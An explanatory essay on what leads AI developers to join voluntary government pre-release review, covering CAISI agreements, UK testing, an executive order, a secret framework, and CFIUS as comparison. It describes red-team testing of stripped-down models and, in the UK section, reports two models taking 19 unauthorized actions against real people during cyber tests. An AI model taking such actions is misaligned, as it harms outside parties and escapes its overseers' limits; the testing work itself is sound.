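# What makes AI developers take part in voluntary government review before release

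## What happens when an AI developer submits a model for government review?

In a voluntary pre-deployment review, a developer lets a government body test an AI model before release, though no law requires it to. The US body that has done most of this work with companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both test frontier models, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and closely examine abilities that bear on national security, such as breaking into computer systems or helping with biological weapons.

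No federal law requires American developers to take part, so firms must decide whether review is worthwhile. That depends partly on what they get in return. Regulators in other fields can offer a clearance, which is a reviewer's formal statement that it will take no action on what a firm submitted. Some also offer a safe harbor, which is a promise that a stated penalty, liability or government action will not follow if the firm meets set conditions. A clearance may not include a safe harbor, and a reviewer with no plans to act today may still be free to act next year. Without a safe harbor, the firm stays open to later intervention, meaning government action against a product after its release, whether or not anyone reviewed it first.

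### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI tests models under agreements with individual companies. In August 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it signed the first two, which were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute, working with its British partner, would suggest ways to make the models safer. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

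On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* includes several terms that were missing from the 2024 announcement. Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing can take place in classified settings. Evaluators from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

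Neither announcement specifies a test length, a deadline for results or a limit on what the government may do with a finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

### One model's passage through review

OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, is a useful example because the testers published an account of their work. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that OpenAI gave the American and British institutes access for a limited period before the launch, and that each ran its own tests. For the hacking tests, the American team drew on specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).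 For biology, it drew on the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

The testers worked in three ways. They asked o1 questions with known answers, usually with a second model grading the replies and a person checking the grades. They also ran o1 as an agent, a program that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, until it succeeded or reached a limit on the number of steps. Finally, they had scientists watch the model work and judge its strengths and weaknesses. Throughout, they compared o1 with four models already on the market to find out how much it added.

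Two government institutes tested o1 before its launch and ranked it differently against comparison models. One used 40 public cybersecurity challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The other, the British institute, used a different set of 47 challenges, most of them private. At its "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% of tasks and the best comparison model 46%. The institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error, and they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

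The version of o1 that the testers had also failed often when using software tools or formatting its output, and they had to adjust their own equipment to work around the faults. They wrote that a version better tuned for tools might have scored higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1. A developer that keeps improving a model after submitting it may therefore release a version that the government has not tested.

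OpenAI received the findings before it released the model. The public summary came out on 18 December, 13 days after the launch, and left out the British institute's biology results. The scores are long out of date, but the sequence of private access, private findings, release and then partial publication is the clearest public example of how an American review runs.

### What the testers receive, and what the developer learns

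The version of a model that a developer submits determines what testers can measure. A publicly sold chatbot refuses dangerous requests partly because of its training and partly because separate programs, called classifiers, scan the conversation and block content they flag as harmful. Testers who have only that version can measure how well these protections work, but not easily what the model would do for someone who got past them.

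According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, its detailed content rules (including specific prohibited requests) and real-time access to its classifiers' scores. The testers worked on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released, and were in daily contact with the company at critical times. They found a range of weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its defenses rather than patch that one flaw.

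A review called "pre-deployment" can continue after release, as OpenAI's experience with CAISI shows. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

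Both companies chose what to publish, and both had reason to praise a partner that can cause them problems. CAISI also had reason to welcome the two posts, which NIST cited as evidence of concrete improvements. Still, a company's admission that it had a vulnerability and fixed it is better evidence than a compliment. Neither post mentions a launch delayed by the testers' findings.

The developer learns where its defenses fail and how its model compares with others on the government's tests. Officials in several agencies learn this too, along with whatever else the developer discloses. The Congressional Research Service saw a drawback for firms, which may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attack tests. It also pointed out that a federal store of such details would attract attackers.

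### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a second route into review and put the security agencies in charge of it. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up the system: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Director of CISA). The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role, although Lutnick had designated CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing.

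Under section 3(a), these officials develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the Director of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company therefore can't look up the threshold to work out whether its model is covered, and has to ask. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model with worrying biology skills but mediocre hacking skills would fall outside the order's definition, though CAISI could still test it under an agreement.

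Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers. Under it, a company can find out whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model, subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The company can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", outside organizations that get the model early, in part so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

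Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". Many accounts wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. An Associated Press report by O'Brien, for example, described vetting for up to a month before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 November. The government's access can start as early as 1 September. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, access would start on 2 October, when the partners already had the model. A developer that uses the full 30 days and then spends a month with partners waits two months between giving the government the model and selling it to the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage, and the government's review can be shorter than 30 days.

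Section 3(c) of the order bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for AI models. This removes one possible legal basis for a licensing rule but does not affect any other. Section 5(a) preserves the authority that departments and agencies already have by law, including the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models later the same month. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its officials, so a developer could not use the order as grounds to sue if an official leaked its secrets or held on to its model for 40 days.

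Presidents put clauses like Sections 5(a) and 5(c) in most executive orders, so their presence here is no sign that anyone planned to use review as a trap. The clauses affect a developer the same way whatever the intent.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline but kept it private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but does not mention it for the framework. A White House official seemed to accept the distinction, telling Axios that officials need not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would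 get the details.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. How these conditions fit with the NSA's cyber threshold is not publicly known. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are outside the framework. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several offices would take part.

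Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The trouble with o1 suggests a good reason for this, since tests of an unfinished version can miss what the finished one can do. But late testing leaves the developer little time to change the model, and a serious finding could delay the launch.

One reported term could restrict developers' use of their own models during review. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, without specifying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that submits a model loses some use of its best system until the review ends. If the limit applies to government employees, it protects the developer without restricting the developer's own use. Firms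 deciding whether to submit would want to know which reading is correct, but those outside the briefings had no text to check.

Accounts also differ on how settled the arrangement was. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. It also reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work, with no single office in charge.

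In August, Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records subject to listed exemptions, to ask for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explained on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Days later the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of substance was blacked out.

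A second response, on 30 October, was more informative, though the government released none of the records it covered. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and the accompanying index. The index lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld it partly on national-security grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials were therefore approving partners more than five weeks before the framework was complete, and they drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

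The framework was still unpublished as of 6 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. It is not publicly known whether officials have changed the text since July.

### The British institute's access

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent, and its work with OpenAI in 2025 went well beyond a month's access to a nearly finished model. The institute says it aims to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. From May to August 2025, its staff met OpenAI's about once a week, across two product launches. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also switched off some protections on request so that the testers could examine one part at a time. They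 filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its defenses between rounds of testing. This kind of access also carries risks. In July 2026, Nolan reported, the institute ran cybersecurity tests with internet access on and key safety classifiers off, and two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

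### What a developer does not get

American reviewers cannot block a release. Under the agreements, CAISI reports its findings and the company decides how to respond, and section 3(c) keeps the order's framework from becoming a license. Some critics think these limits don't hold in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's report. In Yicai, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national-security risk in its model. Events in June 2026 partly support the critics. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. But the pressure in such cases comes from powers and influence that the government has independently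 of review and could use on a developer that had never submitted a model.

A developer also does not get clearance to release its model. The o1 review produced preliminary scores for one version of the model. Neither institute declared the model fit for release or promised not to interfere with it. The published terms of the later CAISI agreements and the order do not provide for such assurances.

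Submitting a model provides no safe harbor either. Even if a developer submitted its model early, fixed every fault the testers found and waited the full 30 days, every agency would keep its existing authority over that model. The officials using that authority would also know more about the model's weaknesses. The seven unpublished pages might contain some assurance about this, but none of the press accounts of the briefings mentions one, and the order would give a developer no way to enforce it.

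## When is it worth a firm's while to submit?

Submitting a model can pay even without a safe harbor. To see when, it helps to put a price on both choices.

A developer that stays out of review can launch when it likes, but the government may later intervene against the model. If intervention has probability p0 and would cost the developer L in lost sales, refunds and repairs, the expected cost of staying out is p0 × L.

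If the developer submits, it may get a direct benefit, B, such as expert testing that it would otherwise have to buy. It bears the cost of any delay to the launch, D, and the cost of preparing the model and exposing its secrets, K. The government can still intervene afterwards, with a chance p1 that may differ from p0, so the developer goes on carrying an average loss of p1 × L. Submitting is the better choice when

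B + (p0 − p1)L > D + K

D includes only the days by which the review delays the launch. A 30-day review that runs alongside the company's own testing might add no delay. K covers staff time and the risk of leaks or theft. The risk that officials will use what they learn to act against the model belongs in p1, so including it in K too would count it twice.

The closest published version of this condition comes from food safety. In *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, Segerson (1998) concluded that a food company would take precautions no law required when the extra market benefit, plus the fall in the damages it expected to pay, was at least as large as the cost. In her model, precautions reduce the chance of contamination, whereas in a review of AI models, p0 and p1 are the chances that officials will act. Firms will find p1 much harder to estimate because officials can change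 their minds after seeing the model.

A firm can benefit from submitting in several ways. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, found that companies use voluntary agreements with regulators to lighten their regulatory burden, build new skills ahead of competitors and show customers that they behave responsibly. For an AI developer, the clearest of these benefits is probably new skills, since government testers have found vulnerabilities in products from OpenAI and Anthropic.

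### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer would lose $300m if the government intervened against its new model. The firm estimates the chance of intervention at 20% without review and 5% with it. Review brings no direct benefit, delays the launch by 20 days at $5m a day, and costs another $20m in preparation and exposure. The lower risk is worth $45m to the firm (15% of $300m), but review would cost it $120m, so it does not submit.

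Suppose the government's testers work at the same time as the firm's own, and the launch slips by only four days. The cost falls to $40m, so the firm submits and comes out $5m ahead. It would break even at a delay of five days. The government's powers and promises are the same in both cases, so the firm's decision changes only because of the schedule.

The table shows what happens when the chances of intervention change too.

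| Case | p0 | p1 | Value of the change in risk | Delay plus other costs | Does the firm submit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-day delay | 20% | 5% | $45m | $120m | No |
| Four-day delay | 20% | 5% | $45m | $40m | Yes |
| Four-day delay, review leaves the risk alone | 20% | 20% | $0 | $40m | No |
| Four-day delay, review alerts the government | 20% | 25% | −$15m | $40m | No |
| 20-day delay, bigger threat, review removes most of it | 50% | 5% | $135m | $120m | Yes |
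| Four-day delay, bigger threat, review leaves it alone | 50% | 50% | $0 | $40m | No |

When review alerts the government, the firm is $15m worse off, not counting the cost of delay. This could happen to a developer whose model has a dangerous ability that officials would otherwise have missed. Review can also give officials less reason to act, even if the government has promised nothing, because testers may find a fault that the developer then fixes. A firm's estimate of p1 will therefore be low if it expects a clean result and high if it has doubts about its model.

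The last two rows show the effect of a more threatening government, which draws firms in only if review lowers the threat. Raising p0 to 50% leads the firm to submit, even with a 20-day delay, if review cuts the risk to 5%. If the risk is 50% with or without review, the firm has no more reason to submit than before. If the threat adds 30 points to both risks, taking them to 50% without review and 35% with it, review is worth $45m, the same as at the start.

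Innes and Sam (2008) quote a description of an early voluntary pollution program at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as "enforcement neutral". Companies that stayed out would get no special scrutiny, and companies that joined would get no relief. Officially, then, p1 equaled p0, so any reward for joining had to come from B. The agency's later Performance Track program increased B by offering less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water-discharge permits.

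The condition assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes, but a cautious firm would usually pay more than $45m to avoid that much risk. The condition also treats L as fixed. If review left the chance of intervention at 20% but gave the developer time to prepare a fallback product, cutting the cost of intervention from $300m to $200m, submitting would still save the developer $20m on average.

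### Self-reporting, where a report closes the case

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied a similar choice, in which people who have caused harm decide whether to turn themselves in. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a penalty s. Someone who confesses avoids examination and pays a smaller, certain penalty r. People confess if r is no larger than p × s. For example, a polluter facing a 10% chance of a $10m fine would confess if the penalty for confessing were $1m or less.

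The authority gains from this too. If it sets r equal to p × s, wrongdoers pay the same on average as before, so the law deters them just as well, and the authority no longer has to pay to examine those who confess. Cautious people also gain, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger one.

The discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. At a 10% chance of detection, a confession must take at least 90% off the fine. If the authority's examinations sometimes miss real violations, the discount has to be larger still. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual discounts were often too small to make confession worthwhile. They also noted that the expense of processing every report, including those from people the authority would never have examined, can outweigh the benefits of encouraging confession.

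Their result is the special case of the participation condition in which B is zero and p1 is also zero because a report closes the case. The certain penalty r corresponds to D + K, the certain loss from review, and p × s corresponds to p0 × L. The firm submits if D + K is no larger than p0 × L.

In the invented example, p0 × L is $60m. That is the most any safe harbor could be worth to the firm, even one that ruled out every kind of later intervention. It would cover the $40m cost of a review with a four-day delay, but not the $120m cost of one with a 20-day delay, so no safe harbor would persuade the firm to submit its model for the slower review.

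American reviewers offer much less than that promise. A developer that submits takes on the burden of a review but still faces an uncertain outcome, so it doesn't get the certainty that makes confession attractive to cautious people. The model also assumes that people know what they have done, whereas a developer may have no idea what the testers will find, which could raise or lower p1.

Kaplow and Shavell offered explanations for why some people stay silent even when the law invites them to report. Some underestimate the penalty or the chance of facing it. Others know that their circumstances make detection unlikely. And some don't realize that a rule applies to them, like a company that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. Because the threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified, a developer may likewise not realize that the order applies to it.

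### Agreements under the threat of a law

Firms sometimes volunteer in the hope of heading off a new law for their whole industry. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a polluter bargaining over how much the polluter will cut emissions. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a requirement. In the single-firm model in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), some agreement always leaves both sides better off. A voluntary deal lets the firm choose its own methods and can spare both sides administrative costs, which creates a saving they can share.

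A firm will concede more when the law is more likely to pass. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that complying with the law would cost $50m and that it has a 40% chance of passing. Holding out then costs the firm $20m on average, so it will agree to measures that cost up to $20m. If the chance rises to 80%, it will accept measures that cost up to $40m. Segerson and Miceli similarly found that a greater threat generally produces a larger cut in pollution. If the threat is great enough, the agreement can achieve the cut that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

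So a firm's willingness to sign is a poor guide to how much the public gets. In the 40% case, a regulator might accept a weak agreement because the alternative is a 60% chance of nothing. Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, explained that an agreement might protect the environment either more or less than a mandate would, depending on the likelihood of regulation, the two sides' bargaining power and the cost to society of raising money for any subsidies.

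Segerson's food-safety model covers the extreme case, in which a mandate is certain to follow if a firm does nothing. The firm then always volunteers, even without a subsidy, because it would have to meet the standard anyway. Meeting it early costs no more and may earn some goodwill.

There is some evidence that firms respond to threats of this kind. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that a greater threat led firms to release less toxic pollution. The measure is imperfect because a place with many conservationists may also have many customers who prefer clean companies, in which case some of the effect would belong in B.

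All of this depends on the agreement reducing the threat of a mandate. In the food-safety model, a firm that adopts the measures faces no mandate afterwards. An AI developer can't get that assurance from CAISI, because an agency's agreement with one company doesn't stop Congress from passing a law the following year. The threat also has to be believable. Segerson warned that a government must be prepared to impose mandatory standards if the voluntary approach fails, and firms that doubt it will do so have little to fear from waiting.

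Voluntary agreements may not bind the firms that sign them. Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* starts from the observation that regulators cannot legally enforce most agreements with polluters. His model suggests that such agreements can still serve society better than legislation, provided that lobbying the legislature is very effective and neither side heavily discounts future costs and benefits. Effective lobbying matters because it makes legislation a poor alternative. The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 were also not legally binding, so a developer that values quick sales over a long relationship with the government could sign and later withhold a model from review.

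When there are several firms, one can also free-ride on the others. Suppose three large developers submit their models and Congress concludes that it needs no law. A fourth developer that submitted nothing also avoids regulation, without going through review. The others' cooperation has lowered its p0, so it has less to gain by joining them. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

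Intervention against a single model differs from a general law because rivals' good behavior does little to protect a company whose system alarms officials. The threat of action against individual models may therefore persuade more firms to submit models for review than the threat of a general law, but only if submitting a model makes action against it less likely.

### When silence counts as bad news

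A firm might also submit because refusing would look bad. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed an argument of this kind, now known as "unraveling". As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes the argument, the firm with the best information reveals it. Audiences then assume that any silent firm has something worse, so the firm with the second-best information reveals its information too, and so on.

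Suppose five developers have models that would score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 on a government safety test. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model is average, at 60, so the developers with scores of 100 and 80 gain by publishing. Customers then know that the unpublished scores average 40, so the developer with a score of 60 publishes too. The remaining two scores average 30, so the developer with a score of 40 publishes. Without any law requiring it, every developer has now published except the one with the worst model, and everyone knows that its model is the worst.

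If the argument held for AI review, developers would line up to be tested. But it needs several things to be true:

- Each firm has a result, and the audience knows that it has one.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- A firm can stay silent about its result but can't lie about it.
- Firms know which results the audience will like.

The last of these is doubtful for AI. A high score on a hacking test may attract a customer that wants to find flaws in its own software but worry an official who is deciding whether to restrict the model. When a firm is unsure what its audience wants, saying nothing can be safest.

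In practice, unraveling is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points to voluntary nutrition labeling, where makers of healthier products disclose and makers of less healthy ones often don't. Unraveling is also incomplete among AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Companies disclosed more about what their models could do than about their risks. The index suggests this is because good capability scores sell products, while admissions of risk can invite lawsuits.

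The argument fails more completely if customers can't find out which of the five developers took part in a review or what the results were. They then treat every model as a 60. The developer with the best model gets no credit for submitting it, and the developer with the worst loses nothing by refusing. The framework that the White House completed in July 2026 comes close to this case, since the government has published neither the results nor the names of the participants.

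If participation is public but the results are secret, outsiders can see which firms refuse, but every participant gets the same credit, whether its model scored 100 or 20. The CAISI agreements work roughly this way. Anyone can see that five large developers have signed, and a rival's absence from the list might raise questions, but the list doesn't show which models each company submitted or how those models performed.

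The developer with a score of 100 could try to set itself apart by publishing its own result, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it picked the best of ten tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. When no result is published, customers can't tell whether the result was bad or the test never took place.

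*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how much outside evaluators should publish about AI developers, concludes that confidentiality may make companies more willing to take part. But confidentiality also leaves outsiders unable to judge the evaluators' work, and relieves the developer of public pressure to fix what they found. In the participation condition, confidentiality lowers K because a bad result stays private, and lowers B because a good result does too. Developers who expect bad results therefore gain most from confidentiality.

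Officials are a different audience, because they know which companies they invited and which declined. If they treat a refusal as a sign of a dangerous model, p0 rises for the companies that refuse, and submitting becomes more attractive. How much officials can infer depends on the cost of review. When review costs $120m, even a developer with a perfectly safe model would refuse, so officials can infer little from a refusal. At $40m, a refusal is more suspicious. Shortening the delay therefore makes review cheaper for firms and makes it harder for them to decline without arousing suspicion.

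## Why do investors file with CFIUS when the law does not require it?

Foreign investors who buy American companies face a choice much like the AI developer's, except that their reviewer can offer protection from later intervention. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) checks such deals for national-security risk. Once it clears a deal, the government can no longer act against it under the investment law, unless the parties misinformed the Committee or broke a condition they had accepted. In the participation condition, clearance therefore brings p1, the chance of later intervention, close to zero.

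Most investors don't have to file, but CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025. Heifetz and Grotto wrote in *CFIUS and the "America First" Investment Policy* (2025) that most filers come forward voluntarily to obtain this safe harbor. Heifetz is a lawyer who practices before CFIUS, and the paper argues for a lighter process, but the Committee's own figures also suggest that most filings are voluntary. Only 51 of the 140 short-form filings in 2025 were compulsory.

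President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, partly to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment, according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in *Take the Money and Run* (Floyd, 2025). It reportedly met only ten times in its first five years and could do little except study deals. Clearance became worth having in 1988, when Congress gave the President power to block or undo a foreign takeover.

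### What the Committee can do

The Treasury Department chairs CFIUS, and eight other departments and White House offices are regular members. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4565, CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It can also review smaller investments in companies that work with critical technologies or critical infrastructure, or that hold sensitive personal data. These smaller investments are covered if they give the investor a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. CFIUS can also review some purchases of land near ports and military bases.

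The Committee can suspend a pending deal while it investigates. It can also negotiate or impose conditions, called mitigation, such as keeping certain data in the United States or barring the new owner from certain technology. If conditions won't solve the problem, it can refer the deal to the President, who can prohibit it or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell. The President must first find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and judge that other laws are inadequate. No court can review those findings or the President's decision to act on them.

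### Declarations and notices

Parties can file a declaration or a notice. A declaration is a short form, generally no more than five pages, and Floyd notes that it has no filing fee. CFIUS has 30 days to respond. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it can't finish its work based on the declaration.

Lawyers call this last answer "the shrug". The parties can close the deal, but they have no safe harbor, and CFIUS now knows about the deal and keeps all its powers over it. They can get a firm answer only by filing a full notice. CFIUS reports that 110 of 925 declarations ended this way from 2018 to 2025. In that period, it never responded to a declaration by opening a review on its own initiative. An AI developer whose model CAISI has tested is in a similar position, though it has no fuller procedure to turn to.

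A notice takes longer and costs more than a declaration. Treasury's fee depends on the size of the deal. There is no fee for a deal worth less than $500,000, but the fee is $75,000 for a deal worth between $50 million and $250 million, and $300,000 for one worth $750 million or more. Parties usually send a draft first. In 2025 officials took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and another 3.44 to accept the formal notice.

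Once the Committee accepts a notice, it has 45 days to review it. If it still has concerns, it opens an investigation of up to 45 days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide on a referred deal, so a single notice can take 120 days from acceptance to decision.

A review can take even longer, because parties who run out of time can withdraw their notice, with CFIUS's approval, and file again. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, the parties withdrew 61 and refiled 51. In most cases, CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the parties wouldn't accept the ones it proposed.

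### What clearance protects

The regulation in *Finality of actions under section 721*, reproduced on the legal-reference site FindLaw, bars the President and the Committee from using their powers over a deal once the Committee has told the parties in writing that the deal is outside its jurisdiction or that it has concluded all action. The same bar applies once the President has announced a decision not to act.

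The safe harbor has two exceptions. The Committee can reopen a deal if a party gave it false or misleading material information, or left material information out. The wording doesn't require an intent to deceive, so a careless omission could end a buyer's protection. The Committee can also reopen a deal if a party materially breaches a mitigation agreement, provided that the agency monitoring the agreement certifies the breach and the Committee concludes that no other remedy is adequate. Congress narrowed the safe harbor somewhat in 2018 by removing the requirement that the breach be intentional.

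CFIUS can't reopen a deal it has cleared merely because a new President takes a harder line, relations with the buyer's country worsen, or the company becomes far more important than anyone expected. The government therefore bears the risk that its first judgment was wrong, and this protection is a large part of what the investor gains by filing.

The protection covers only one deal under one law. Officials keep their powers under every other law, including export controls, and Congress can pass a new one. If CFIUS clears an investor's minority stake and the investor later gains control, CFIUS can review that as a new transaction.

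### Deals that nobody files

A non-notified transaction is a deal that CFIUS could review but the parties didn't submit. The Committee has a call-in power over these deals, so it can open a review without a filing from the parties. Officials usually ask the parties for information first, then request a notice if they are still worried. If the parties refuse, a member agency can file a notice itself with a senior official's approval. Floyd doubts that "request" is the right word when the agency asking can also set in motion a forced sale.

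The regulation on notices, also on FindLaw, appears to bar agencies from filing their own notice more than three years after a deal closes. Past that point, only the Committee's Chairperson, the Treasury Secretary, can file one, after consulting the other members. A deal that worries the Treasury enough can therefore be reviewed however old it is. By contrast, Britain's investment-screening law sets a five-year limit for deals in sectors where notification isn't compulsory.

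CFIUS faces a firm deadline for one small group of investors, those from Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom who qualified for lighter treatment but lost that status after closing. It normally has one year to call in their exempted investments, and never more than three.

### Four investors who closed without clearance

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese executives, bought four small wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. Ralls filed a notice with CFIUS only in June, after the deal had closed and officials had shown interest. CFIUS ordered it to stop building. In September President Barack Obama ordered it to sell the projects within 90 days and remove what it had installed.

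Ralls, which valued its interests at more than $6 million, sued. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court found that Ralls had not given up those rights by closing the deal before the review, but it left intact the President's power to order a sale. Other investors learned that a site's surroundings could matter more than the business on it, and that a lawsuit could win them a fairer procedure but probably would not let them keep the asset.

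The Chinese gaming company Kunlun bought 60% of Grindr, a dating app for gay men, in 2016 and the rest in 2018, for about $245 million in total, without filing with CFIUS. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020) reports that CFIUS raised concerns in 2019 about foreign access to Americans' personal information, and that Kunlun then gave up the company. Kunlun made a large profit on the forced sale, which brought about $608 million in 2020, but it lost a growing business and its plan to list Grindr on the stock market. Many dealmakers in 2016 did not see a dating app as a security asset. After the sale, lawyers had good reason to ask what personal data a target company held.

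ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, bought the lip-syncing app Musical.ly in 2017 for a reported $1 billion without filing with CFIUS. It later argued that Musical.ly was a Chinese-run business. ByteDance merged the app into TikTok in 2018, and TikTok became one of the most popular apps in the United States. CFIUS opened a review of the purchase in 2019, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the assets that supported TikTok's American operations.

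ByteDance challenged the order in court, the two sides put the case on hold, and the sale did not take place under that order. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale. By then the business was worth many times what ByteDance had paid, so L in the participation condition had grown with it. A buyer that skips review because a target is small may have much more to lose if the business grows and the government later orders a sale.

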